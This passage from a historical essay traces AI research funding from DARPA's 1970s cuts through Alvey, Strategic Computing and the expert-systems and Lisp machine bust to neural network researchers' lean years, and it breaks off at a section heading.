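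Disappointment probably made AI easier to cut. Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, later told Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much and felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. He also said some people at DARPA wanted to teach these researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. But results alone didn't decide what DARPA kept funding. It ended the speech programme even though one of the programme's systems had come close to the target or passed it.

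The Lighthill report, a critical British survey of 1973, may have contributed too. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel that raised some of the same doubts, and the two reviews helped to move DARPA's money out of robotics. But Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office in the 1980s, said the report "didn't affect this country". Roberts had created the formal AI programme four years earlier, so the report didn't begin the change, but it could still have damaged robotics, which Lighthill had criticised especially sharply.

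DARPA's managers most directly influenced what happened to particular projects. Roberts gave AI its own budget line, Lukasik demanded milestones and Heilmeier asked for near-term military uses. The law left them considerable discretion in these decisions. Licklider later wished he had been "more determined and more patient" in explaining AI to Heilmeier, who went on to promote the subject at Texas Instruments. When Robert Kahn took over the computing office in 1979, he set out to restore the basic research budget. A different director in 1975 would still have faced a tight budget, but might have cut something else.

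### How the laboratories adapted

The easiest response was to describe the same research differently. Newell said some people at DARPA saw talk of applications as a tactic for getting money that would also support basic research, which he called "playing the game". This tactic needed sympathetic officials, and others at the agency cared only about the products. Milestones also created a new risk, because critics could easily call a laboratory a failure if it missed a date it had promised.

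Other groups took on military problems. Heilmeier asked some AI researchers to help identify Morse code operators by their style of tapping, and others to automate the work of Navy specialists who recognised submarines from paper recordings of underwater sound. In return, DARPA would keep funding their basic research. Heilmeier thought both efforts were reasonably successful and said they gave him something useful to show Congress. The researchers gave up time and some control over their choice of problems, but this was better than losing the money for basic research.

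Civilian agencies were a third possibility. In the October 1970 law, Congress said it wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund a larger share of basic research, and much of DARPA's basic computing research did move there. NSF funded AI topics including pattern recognition and theorem proving, but it mainly supported individual researchers across many universities. This suited a professor with a few students better than a laboratory with a robot and a large technical staff. The Nixon administration also pushed NSF towards research on national problems such as education and the environment, so researchers who moved there still faced demands for relevance. NASA and the National Institutes of Health funded AI as well, but for their own missions. The chemistry program DENDRAL, for example, had started in the 1960s with a NASA grant because the agency expected to land unmanned spacecraft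 on other planets.

### Which centres kept their money

MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon fared best among the main centres, and SRI fared worst. The National Research Council attributes SRI's losses to its heavy commitment to robotics. Work on its robot Shakey had produced lasting advances, including STRIPS, a method for planning a sequence of actions, but SRI still lost funding once DARPA began to expect practical results. SRI was also a partner in the speech system that nobody tested.

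The other three did a wider range of work, which probably helped. Each trained graduate students and did computing research that DARPA wanted for reasons besides AI. Stanford had expert systems, which suited the new demand for applications, and Carnegie Mellon had the most successful speech system. All three also had long-standing ties to the computing office, though it is hard to tell how much these helped after 1975, when Heilmeier insisted that DARPA funded ideas and not universities.

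## How did governments bring AI money back in the 1980s?

In 1983 and 1984, Britain, the United States and the European Economic Community started large computing programmes that included AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in Tokyo in October 1981, gave officials their best argument for the spending. Britain's Alvey Programme shows most clearly how new money reached people who had kept working through the 1970s. The programme revived several university groups, but most of its money went to other kinds of computing, and the British government let it end after five years.

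### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent much of the 1970s getting rival Japanese companies to do research together, especially on microchips. It then planned a new type of computer that would work on many parts of a problem at once, understand and produce speech, and use AI. MITI intended the project to run for ten years from 1982 and cost about £700 million, according to Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on 61 interviews.

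The Japanese based much of the design on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the program can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent. The method seemed to suit parallel computers because, when a question had many possible chains of reasoning, each processor could follow a different one. Logic programming began partly in Bernard Meltzer's department at Edinburgh, which Michie calls its "seed-bed" worldwide. Work that had survived the Lighthill report in Britain became part of a Japanese challenge to British industry ten years later.

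MITI invited foreign governments to send observers to the launch and presented the project as academic research for the good of mankind. Most visitors thought it was a bid to dominate the computer industry. The results disappointed many people. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, one reviewer praised the work as productive but thought it had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems. The reviewer also thought the first announcement had raised expectations no project could have met.

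### Plans that were older than the Japanese challenge

Some of the rival programmes were under discussion before the Tokyo conference. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived the European programme, ESPRIT, in 1979 because European firms were losing ground to American and Japanese ones.

In Britain, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, a logic-programming researcher at Imperial College London, were lobbying for an AI programme by August 1981. A month later the engineering board of the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC, the successor to the council that had commissioned Lighthill's report) proposed cutting microelectronics research by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of SERC decided the best defence was to propose a national programme far larger than the budget they stood to lose. Keliher found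 that they tried several approaches without success. The Japanese plans then gave them a reason ministers would listen to.

In January 1982, SERC held a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford, attended by all six members of the British delegation to Tokyo. They and their colleagues proposed spending £250 million over five years on a single theme, "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), a new name for AI. Even in this proposal, only £60 million was for IKBS research and demonstrations, compared with £110 million for microchips and the tools for designing them.

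AI's share shrank once industry took over the planning. A committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom, with members from GEC, Plessey, ICL and other companies, began meeting in April 1982. It made intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS) one of four technologies in the plan, alongside microchips, software engineering and the man-machine interface, which included speech recognition and displays. The companies had the most to gain from the microchip work, and the industrialist who wrote that part of the plan reused a draft from ESPRIT, the European research programme.

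### Three programmes compared with Japan's

| Programme | Years | Budget | Who paid | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | From 1982, for a planned ten years | About £700 million planned | Mainly the Japanese government | Purpose of the new computers |
| Alvey | 1983–1988 | £350 million | Government £200 million, industry £150 million | One of four technologies |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | US Defense Department | Main goal, alongside chips and parallel computers |
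| ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the unit of account before the euro) | Half the European Community, half the participants | Part of one of five areas |

DARPA designed Strategic Computing around three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Each application was supposed to set targets for AI research, which would in turn set targets for hardware. For example, a vehicle following a road at a certain speed needs a vision program that can analyse each picture in a fraction of a second, and the program needs a computer fast enough to run it. But the applications, the AI and the hardware were all being developed at once, so the vehicle's builders had to start with computers they could already buy.

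Strategic Computing also paid for chip manufacturing and for parallel machines such as the Connection Machine, so not all of its budget can be counted as AI funding. In their commissioned history, the closest thing to an official verdict, Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme did a good deal for parallel computing but never produced the general machine intelligence that had justified it.

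Twelve large companies planned ESPRIT, including the British firms GEC, Plessey and ICL. Most of its AI research came under "advanced information processing". The other areas were microelectronics, software, office systems and computer-controlled manufacturing. Georghiou (2018) notes in *To every thing there is a season* that European research programmes were still using ESPRIT's project structures more than 30 years later.

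### Who got the Alvey money

The Department of Industry provided £110 million of Alvey's £200 million of public money, SERC provided £50 million and the Ministry of Defence provided £40 million. By 1987 the programme had spent £34.7 million, about 17 per cent of the public money, on IKBS projects and on publicising them. Almost half of this spending, £16.9 million, paid for new computer architectures. The rest of IKBS therefore received only about 9 per cent of the public money, though the man-machine interface budget also funded some speech and vision research.

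The Alvey directorate drew many of its staff from industry, which Keliher argues let large defence and telecommunications companies steer the programme towards their own short-term interests. IKBS fitted this pattern less well than the microchip work did, since universities ran 49 of its 103 projects without an industrial partner and companies ran only seven without a university. Even so, ICL received £4.9 million from the IKBS budget, more than twice as much as any university. One vision project, which GEC, Plessey and British Aerospace shared with Queen Mary College, cost £1.25 million and had obvious military uses.

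The change was still large for universities. SERC's grants for information technology rose from £23.6 million in 1981–82 to £71.5 million in 1985–86, while its grants for physics hardly grew. Some of the money came from other sciences. One official recalled that the agricultural research council had seriously cut back its work on new strains of raspberries to help pay for Alvey.

### The 1982 review and a new name

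Roger Needham, the Cambridge computer scientist who had supported Lighthill in 1973, took part in almost every stage of the British revival. He went to Tokyo in October 1981 and to Abingdon in January 1982. The Alvey committee added him after its first meeting, when members noticed that they had nobody from a university. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a review of British AI for SERC, which recommended giving Edinburgh more staff and better facilities.

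Lighthill had consulted both men for his own survey. In his reply to the new review, quoted by Agar, he complained that "they" wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences, which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was not. The argument had little effect this time. Needham's lack of enthusiasm for AI probably helped, because officials could hardly dismiss the recommendation as a bid for grants.

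The new name also helped. Georghiou writes that by 1981 leading AI academics wanted to escape both Lighthill's verdict and the vaguer label "expert systems", which led to the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). The term covered programs that perform a task by drawing inferences from stored knowledge. Sparck Jones (1984), in *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)*, records that a SERC subcommittee proposed an IKBS programme in May 1982, four months before the Alvey committee proposed a larger one.

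The label also affected which research got money. Logic programming and automated planning fitted easily, because officials could justify them as computing or operations research. Michie complains that machine learning didn't fit, and that individuals and companies had to rescue some of it without government help. He favoured machine learning, so he may be exaggerating. But programs whose main job is to acquire knowledge do fit awkwardly under a definition based on applying it. Machine learning later turned out to be the more important half of the field.

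### Were the surviving groups better placed?

Imperial College had the most IKBS projects of any university, with 18, followed by Edinburgh with 14 and Sussex with 10. Edinburgh also received more SERC money under Alvey than any other university, £5.3 million across all four technologies. Edinburgh and Sussex had both kept AI groups going through the 1970s. Michie had moved to the Turing Institute in Glasgow, one of two places where company employees could spend six months learning IKBS methods.

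Sussex had a product to offer as well as people. Its researchers had developed POPLOG, a set of programming tools, before Alvey began, and a company called Systems Designers was marketing it. Alvey put more than £280,000 into improving POPLOG, which already had users. A group starting from nothing in 1983 could not have offered an established product. By 1987 more than 600 sites held POPLOG licences.

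Keeping trained staff was useful, but it didn't guarantee a large share of the funding. Essex had kept its AI group too, but it was not among the leading IKBS universities. Manchester, whose main strength was computer hardware, received £1.34 million for six IKBS projects, nearly as much as Edinburgh's £1.39 million for 14. The money went to people who could build new machines as well as to those who had kept working on AI.

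### Did Britain have enough specialists?

The consultant Erik Arnold's official evaluation of the IKBS programme was favourable. *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989) summarises it as finding that the programme had greatly revived British AI, although at the start very few scientists and probably only one university department could do the work. Arnold also credits the programme with strengthening the academic community and beginning to build AI skills in industry.

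SERC's trouble in finding someone to run IKBS supports his view of the shortage. Prominent academics did not want to give up research for management, and British scientists in the United States, who earned more than SERC could offer, did not want to come back. Thomas took the post temporarily but held it for almost three and a half years. In one project, Cambridge and the company High Level Hardware set out to adapt a computer for logical inference. Two assistants left after nine months, and the project ended. Georghiou, who helped evaluate Alvey as a whole, also lists recruiting and keeping staff among its problems.

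But Arnold's "one department" seems too low. By 1985 SERC had received 158 applications for IKBS research and approved 72, so it had enough applicants to turn some away. Several good vision researchers did return from America. The more serious shortage may have been in companies. In November 1984 Brian Oakley, Alvey's director, worried that industry was doing too little IKBS research for a decent programme.

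Project monitors' ratings from 1986 fit that explanation. The monitors rated progress good or excellent in 73 per cent of the industrial IKBS projects, but rated commercial exploitation that highly in only 26 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for microchips. Academics could do research that their partners lacked the staff and inclination to turn into products.

The rules made matters worse. The directorate bought GEC's untried Series 63 computer in bulk because it was British, which Oakley later called "an expensive mistake". AI researchers suffered more from it than software engineers did, according to *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a former official's review of Oakley's memoir. The AI groups had far more money than they'd had during the dispute over Edinburgh's DEC-10 a decade earlier, but they faced a similar problem.

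The wider evaluation by Georghiou and his colleagues found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims and created a much bigger research community. Its overall conclusion was still gloomy, because GEC, Plessey and other British firms kept losing ground. That is a reasonable criticism of Alvey as industrial policy, but a researcher who had struggled to get funding in the 1970s might have judged the programme more favourably.

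### Neural networks get a hearing

Late in the decade, some of these funders also began funding neural network research. ESPRIT's second phase paid for Pygmalion, a project to build programming tools for neural networks, and ANNIE, which tested neural networks on industrial problems.

In the United States, Jasper Lupo of DARPA asked for ideas about neural networks in 1987 and received almost 300 papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) gives his reasons for ordering a national review: about 2,000 people had attended a conference on the subject in San Diego that summer, Europe and Japan had begun to promote their own programmes, and AI in general was being critically re-examined. People disagreed about whether neural networks were the next era of computing or old promises repackaged.

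The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one from Marvin Minsky, the perceptron's best-known critic. The steering committee included Stephen Lukasik and George Heilmeier, the two DARPA directors who had made the agency's AI researchers promise milestones in the 1970s. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job.

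Bernard Widrow, the study's director, had worked on neural networks since about 1960, and many panel members were active in the field. He still warned that hype had made the field controversial and that neural networks had to solve some important problem better than anything else could. The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988, DARPA announced $33 million for 17 months and said any further money would depend on the results, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That is about $23 million a year, less than half the suggested rate, but it was new money at a time when DARPA was losing patience with other kinds of AI.

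### What a field could expect after waiting

British AI researchers waited about ten years for another large national programme. Nobody in the field could have predicted when it would come, because the timing depended on a Japanese ministry and on a quarrel over the microelectronics budget. Researchers could control whether they still had a working group and a proposal when ministers became interested, and Michie and Kowalski had theirs before the Tokyo conference.

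The recovery is less encouraging for research that doesn't promise a product. Ministers funded AI because they feared foreign companies would dominate a valuable market, and they gave industry a large say in how to spend the money. The same fear could just as easily lead a government to fund faster development and leave research on AI's risks to others. Safety research would then need a different argument, or funders with different motives.

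The new money didn't last either. Both the Abingdon group and the Alvey committee had wanted ten years of IKBS research, since much of it was too basic to produce useful results in five. By 1988, when Ostler became one of the officials responsible for IKBS, his department had forgotten the ten-year timescale. Alvey's successor offered less than £60 million over three years, at most half Alvey's annual rate, with tighter limits on payments to companies. Its director, Timothy Walker, reasoned that if Alvey had taught companies and universities to collaborate, they no longer needed the subsidy, and if it hadn't, more subsidy wouldn't help. Ostler thought this overlooked the damage to researchers, whom the government had encouraged to build a community and then left unsure whether anyone still valued their work.

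## What did the expert-systems bust destroy, and what did it spare?

The bust of the late 1980s ended the Lisp machine business and most hopes of a separate expert-systems industry. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt, while most of the better-known software companies survived by consulting or changing their products. Universities kept teaching AI, and companies kept using rule-based programs under names such as "business logic". Some engineers moved into ordinary software, scheduling and military logistics, but the evidence for this comes mostly from individual careers.

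### A computer built for one language

Lisp stores both programs and data as lists, which can grow while a program runs. This suited AI research but took a lot of memory. The PDP-10 that most American laboratories used had 18-bit addresses, so a program could refer to only about 262,000 (2¹⁸) memory locations. Researchers also had to share each PDP-10, which slowed down when several of them ran large programs. In 1974 Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight of MIT's AI Laboratory set out to build a single-user computer with hardware designed to run Lisp.

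*Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that a short program for calculating factorials took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, but 10 instructions and 160 bits on an early Lisp machine. The Lisp machine also had a mouse, windows and tools that let a programmer pause a program, change it and resume it. Russell Noftsker, a founder of Symbolics, claimed that it made programmers ten times as productive, although they first had to learn a new set of commands.

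By 1980, other laboratories wanted MIT's Lisp machine, and 15 to 20 people at MIT were spending most of their time on it, according to Phillips's thesis on 1980s AI companies, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999). MIT did not want to become a manufacturer. Greenblatt founded LMI and hoped to fund its growth from sales, while Noftsker, Knight and others founded Symbolics and looked for venture capital.

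### From founding to bankruptcy

LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, but by the end of 1983 it had sold only 23, all built by hand. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company that year. It soon tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and sold its own Lisp machine, the Explorer, at prices LMI couldn't match. LMI's sales were $10 million in 1984. By late 1985 it had grown to 170 people and raised $40 million, but it hadn't made a profit since 1980. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987.

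Symbolics did much better for a while. It had 300 employees at the start of 1984, went public that November and eventually employed more than 1,000 people. In 1986 it held 58 per cent of a Lisp machine market worth about $200 million, compared with 13 per cent for LMI, 12 per cent for Texas Instruments and 9 per cent for Xerox. Its sales then fell quickly, as figures from Graylin and colleagues show.

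| Fiscal year | Products | Services, such as training and consulting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45 per cent in two years. Customers still wanted its staff's help, and income from services doubled, but the increase replaced only 28 per cent of the lost product sales. The company had also signed ten-year leases on new offices in 1986, expecting growth that never came. Noftsker wanted to design new hardware while the company's president wanted to concentrate on existing products, and both left in 1988. The next chief executive cut the workforce to 450.

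Withington (1991), in *The Lisp Machine*, a draft written at Symbolics, admitted that many Lisp machine makers were gone but thought reports of the machine's death were greatly exaggerated. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy 18 months later, in January 1993.

Lisp machines were a sideline for Xerox and Texas Instruments. Xerox sold cheaper models, starting at $9,995. It moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it the next year. Texas Instruments stopped selling the Explorer in 1991.

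### Why cheaper computers won

Lisp machine makers sold too few computers to spread their costs. Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, and in 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide. A company that spent $20 million designing a computer would have to recover $10,000 on each one if it sold 2,000, but only $200 if it sold 100,000. Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations to many kinds of engineers and programmers, and used processors from chip makers with far larger sales than Symbolics.

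Ordinary chips were also improving fast. If their speed doubles every 18 months, a specialized machine that starts four times as fast loses its lead in three years unless its maker improves it too. Symbolics delivered the 3600 about a year late and its next generation about two years late. At that rate, ordinary chips become about 2.5 times as fast in two years.

By 1988, Sun workstations that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000, while Symbolics machines cost $36,000 to $125,000. Weinreb, a Symbolics founder, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that new versions of Lisp for ordinary computers weren't quite as good but were "good enough for most purposes". Sun's customers could also run a growing range of other software. He says Symbolics was slow to admit any of this, and that colleagues treated anyone who raised it as an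 outsider.

Symbolics' customer base made it more vulnerable. It sold well to laboratories that wrote their own AI programs, but it knew it also needed customers who would buy a machine just to run finished applications. Only one outside company, the computer-aided design firm ICAD, made a product that required a Symbolics machine. DARPA funded many of the laboratories that bought its machines. Graylin and colleagues trace much of the demand to the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Weinreb disputes this but thinks their argument holds if one replaces Star Wars with DARPA.

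Former employees and investors often blamed bad management, with some reason. Symbolics spent lavishly, made its own displays and printers, and didn't sell its admired software separately from its hardware until it was too late. But Knight told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with better managers. LMI, Xerox and Texas Instruments also failed in this market under quite different managers, which suggests he was right.

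### What XCON saved and what it cost

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its VAX computers. John McDermott, one of the 1984 panellists, designed it.

DEC built computers to order. A typical one had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and there were many restrictions on how they could fit together. XCON turned a customer's requirements into a complete plan for the factory. For example, a rule might add a cabinet when the existing ones had no room for another drive. The first version had 480 rules. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that XCON removed a long stage of review and testing and shortened deliveries by months. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

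The rules needed constant upkeep, because each new component could require new rules and changes to old ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. At a guessed $100,000 each per year, they would have cost $5.9 million, or about 15 per cent of the reported savings, so the systems would still have been a bargain.

An expert system like DEC's would have been a much worse bargain for a smaller company. The savings grow with the number of orders, but the number of rules depends mostly on how many components there are and how they fit together. A manufacturer with an equally complicated product and a tenth of DEC's orders might save $4 million a year and need almost as many people to maintain the rules. It would then lose money even though the system worked well. Companies that bought expert systems to save on scarce experts also had to hire AI specialists,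 whose wages had risen because they were scarce too.

Some other buyers did well. American Express used the Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build, and the productivity savings alone gave a return of 45 to 67 per cent. But this system also needed a fair amount of consulting from its vendor, Inference. Most buyers had less success, and Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into regular use.

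Most vendors sold shells, which were tools for building expert systems, to customers who wanted finished systems. The customer's computing department had to interview specialists, write the rules, often in Lisp, and connect the system to company databases written in other languages. Teknowledge, one of the main vendors, at first demonstrated its shell to corporate buyers with a program that chose wine for a meal, which did little to help them imagine a use for the shell.

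Even a good system could fail because it handled too small a part of the job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up so little of a doctor's day that automating it would not have saved much time. Other projects failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Northwest Orient dropped a system for setting seat prices when it merged with another airline, because managers thought the project was a distraction.

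### What happened to the software companies

Business magazines called the four leading vendors (IntelliCorp, Teknowledge, Inference and Carnegie Group) the "Gang of Four". In 1986 forecasters expected the AI market to reach between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990. Actual revenue was around $400 million, although Phillips warns that reputable magazines often printed very different figures for the same year.

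Teknowledge saw part of the problem early, and at the end of 1985 it became the first of the four to abandon Lisp for C, a language that ordinary companies used. It still lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 and merged with a maker of manufacturing systems. IntelliCorp kept its main product in Lisp much longer and made its last profit in 1989. A $34 million sale of the company fell through in 1991, and IntelliCorp moved into other business software.

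Inference had weaker ties to the leading AI universities and had trouble getting DARPA contracts, so it had to find more private customers, which became an advantage when DARPA's funding shrank. It also adapted its shell to almost every common type of computer. Even so, its consulting unit brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit from 1988 to 1990. The company later found a good market in call-centre software.

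Carnegie Group earned 90 per cent of its revenue from custom work in 1986, mostly for large companies that also owned shares in it. By 1992, after years of losses, it had made a profit for eight quarters in a row. That year it lost its defence business, which had provided 40 per cent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. In 1996 a telecommunications client cancelled a contract worth 30 per cent of its revenue. Its staff had skills that many customers could use, but the company relied too much on a few customers.

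All four companies outlasted the winter in some form. Phillips profiled ten software companies founded before the bust and listed only one, Palladian, as bankrupt in 1999, whereas both Lisp machine makers in the thesis had failed. Some of the other nine survived only as a product or division of a larger firm by then. Phillips chose prominent companies from among dozens, and obscure ones may well have failed more often.

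### DARPA's cuts

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought little of expert systems and cut the office's spending on AI. The agency turned towards high-performance computing, in which fast numerical calculation mattered more than logic. Haigh also attributes the cuts to the Reagan administration's budget reductions and to disappointing results in several Strategic Computing projects.

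DARPA's retreat hurt AI companies both as contractors and as suppliers to university laboratories. Phillips thinks these companies could have survived on corporate customers alone, but were so used to government customers that they struggled to change. The bust had begun before DARPA's retreat, however, since LMI was bankrupt by April 1987 and sales of Symbolics machines were falling that year.

DARPA kept funding some AI research. Its speech-recognition work was going well, and it was starting to fund neural networks. The effect of the cuts on a university group must have depended heavily on whether the group worked on expert systems or on something DARPA still wanted.

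### Conferences, universities and corporate groups

Haigh's figures for the fall in conference attendance after 1986 combine several meetings, so they don't show how many people the AAAI conference lost. They may also overstate the loss of researchers. By 1984 the AAAI meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, and some of the people who stopped coming were presumably vendors or potential buyers of expert systems.

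Universities changed more slowly than companies. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. Grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1990 might have had to find other work, while tenured professors could wait for funding to recover.

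AI groups inside large companies are less well documented. They could no longer expect to win money or respect by calling their work AI, and some carried on under other names. Nobody seems to know how many closed, or how many of their members kept doing similar work.

Conference paper titles roughly show how quickly the "expert system" label faded. In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference for AI applications already in use, and Senator counted the papers with "expert" in their titles. There were 21 out of 73 (29 per cent) from 1989 to 1991, and 16 out of 86 (19 per cent) from 1992 to 1996. The total number of papers fell from 30 in 1989 to 16 in 1993, then stayed about level. So engineers were still deploying AI systems in the middle of the winter, and some still called them expert systems, but the term vanished from titles at the main research conference.

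Researchers applying for grants renamed their work "decision support", "optimisation" or "machine intelligence". Companies sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and database makers such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Participants told Phillips that once a program succeeded, people stopped calling it AI. This renaming makes it easy to underestimate how far the methods survived, but also easy to exaggerate it, because almost any program that applies rules can look like a descendant of expert systems.

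### Where people and methods went

Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 with several colleagues to found Object Design. They had built a database for Lisp programmers and now made one for C++, a language with far more users. He later worked at ITA Software on an airline reservation system whose core was in Lisp. Patrick Dussud, a leading Lisp expert at Texas Instruments, went on to direct the technology that runs many of Microsoft's programming languages. Automatic recovery of unused memory, which Lisp had relied on for years, became common in mainstream programming.

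Other people moved into scheduling and planning, long the work of operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources well. In 1988 Sanjiv Sidhu, from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, founded the company that became i2 Technologies. Its software worked out how one change, such as a late delivery, would affect the rest of a factory's schedule. In 1995 i2 took over steel-mill scheduling programs from Carnegie Group. Its revenue in 1998 was $362 million, more than three times Symbolics' highest annual revenue.

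Defence logistics was another outlet. Patrick Winston, director of MIT's AI Laboratory, and three others founded Ascent Technology in 1986. Their first system assigned aircraft to airport gates, and the expert system was only a small part of it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US military needed to move troops and supplies quickly, and Ascent's staff spent ten weeks writing a planning system called DART. Defence work later made up about a third of the company's revenue. This account comes from an interview with Winston, who also supervised Phillips's thesis, so it isn't an independent judgment of Ascent's success.

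Some methods survived without the company that had sold them. NASA liked Inference's expert-system shell but needed a version for ordinary computers, so it wrote its own, called CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply. CLIPS was widely used by the late 1990s.

### Who could move

People whose skills were useful on other machines or to other customers generally had more options. The team that wrote LMI's industrial control software left in the summer of 1986, less than a year before LMI's bankruptcy, and founded Gensym, which by 1999 had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. LMI's hardware engineers had designed a processor for a market that was disappearing, so they could look for other jobs but couldn't carry on the business elsewhere. A safety team whose methods work on only one company's model might face a similar difficulty.

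Being able to move didn't guarantee success, because timing and money mattered as well as skill. Teknowledge changed languages early and still came close to collapse. Symbolics had excellent programmers and growing income from services, but that income wasn't nearly enough to support a company of its size.

A group could also survive with a very specialised project if it found new funders. In 1984, at a research consortium of American companies, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense in a form computers could use. Some of the companies later complained about the cost, and the consortium ended the project in 1994. Lenat licensed the technology, founded Cycorp and continued nearly the same research with money from Apple, the National Security Agency and the drug company Glaxo, among others.

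These cases come mostly from founders' memories, interviews and the business press, which tend to cover people who started companies. None of these sources is comparable to Fleck's survey of British researchers, so the share of American engineers who left AI after 1987 is unknown. These accounts would all leave out a programmer who lost a job at Symbolics in 1988 and spent the next decade maintaining payroll software.

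## How did neural network researchers keep working when they were out of fashion?

Many neural network researchers relied on funding meant for other work. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, they held posts in psychology, brain science and engineering, and often knew little of one another's work. Small meetings began to bring them together in 1979 and led to summer schools, an annual workshop, a conference and a journal. When neural networks went out of fashion again, from the mid-1990s to about 2006, these contacts helped a few researchers continue. But reviewers rejected many of their papers, and the group at Bell Labs lost its main project when AT&T broke up.

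### How much harm did *Perceptrons* do?

Neural network research was already in trouble by 1969, when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks. Many histories date the first lean period from that book. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews, identifies three American groups that might have answered it. Two had moved to other work before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics when funding for its neural network machine ran out in 1966.

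The third group was Frank Rosenblatt's at Cornell. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, whose grants in the 1960s were around $40,000 or $50,000. DARPA could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt never got that much money because he didn't promise a large practical pay-off. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get more money well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's best-known defender, died in a boating accident in 1971, when it badly needed defending.

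The book's proofs covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called the question an important one for research to settle. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In a later article, Olazaran attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders had gained control of money and posts. Others prefer a technical explanation. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody in the 1960s could train one with several layers.

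The technical explanation is strong. Backpropagation, which researchers adopted in the 1980s, compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This requires units whose output varies smoothly. Most units in the 1960s were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually left the output unchanged and gave no indication of which way to adjust the weight.

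Computers were also slow. In their 1986 work, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. Training took 2,825 passes through the 16 possible input patterns, or 45,200 trials. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficiently" in the 1960s had meant a few thousand trials. Someone who discovered backpropagation in 1965 might therefore have had trouble convincing anyone that it was useful.

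So the book can't be why the Stanford groups left or why Rosenblatt ran short of money. It probably did more harm by discouraging newcomers. Minsky said in 1981 that he and Papert had finished off all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

Papert also accidentally helped recruit one of the field's future leaders. Around 1980 Yann LeCun, an engineering student in France, read the transcript of a debate on language between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget, in which Papert praised the perceptron's ability to learn. LeCun spent his free Wednesday afternoons in a library looking for more. He told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* (2026) that he found almost everyone in the West had stopped working on such machines, and that Papert was one of the people who had made them stop.

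### Finding a job in another subject

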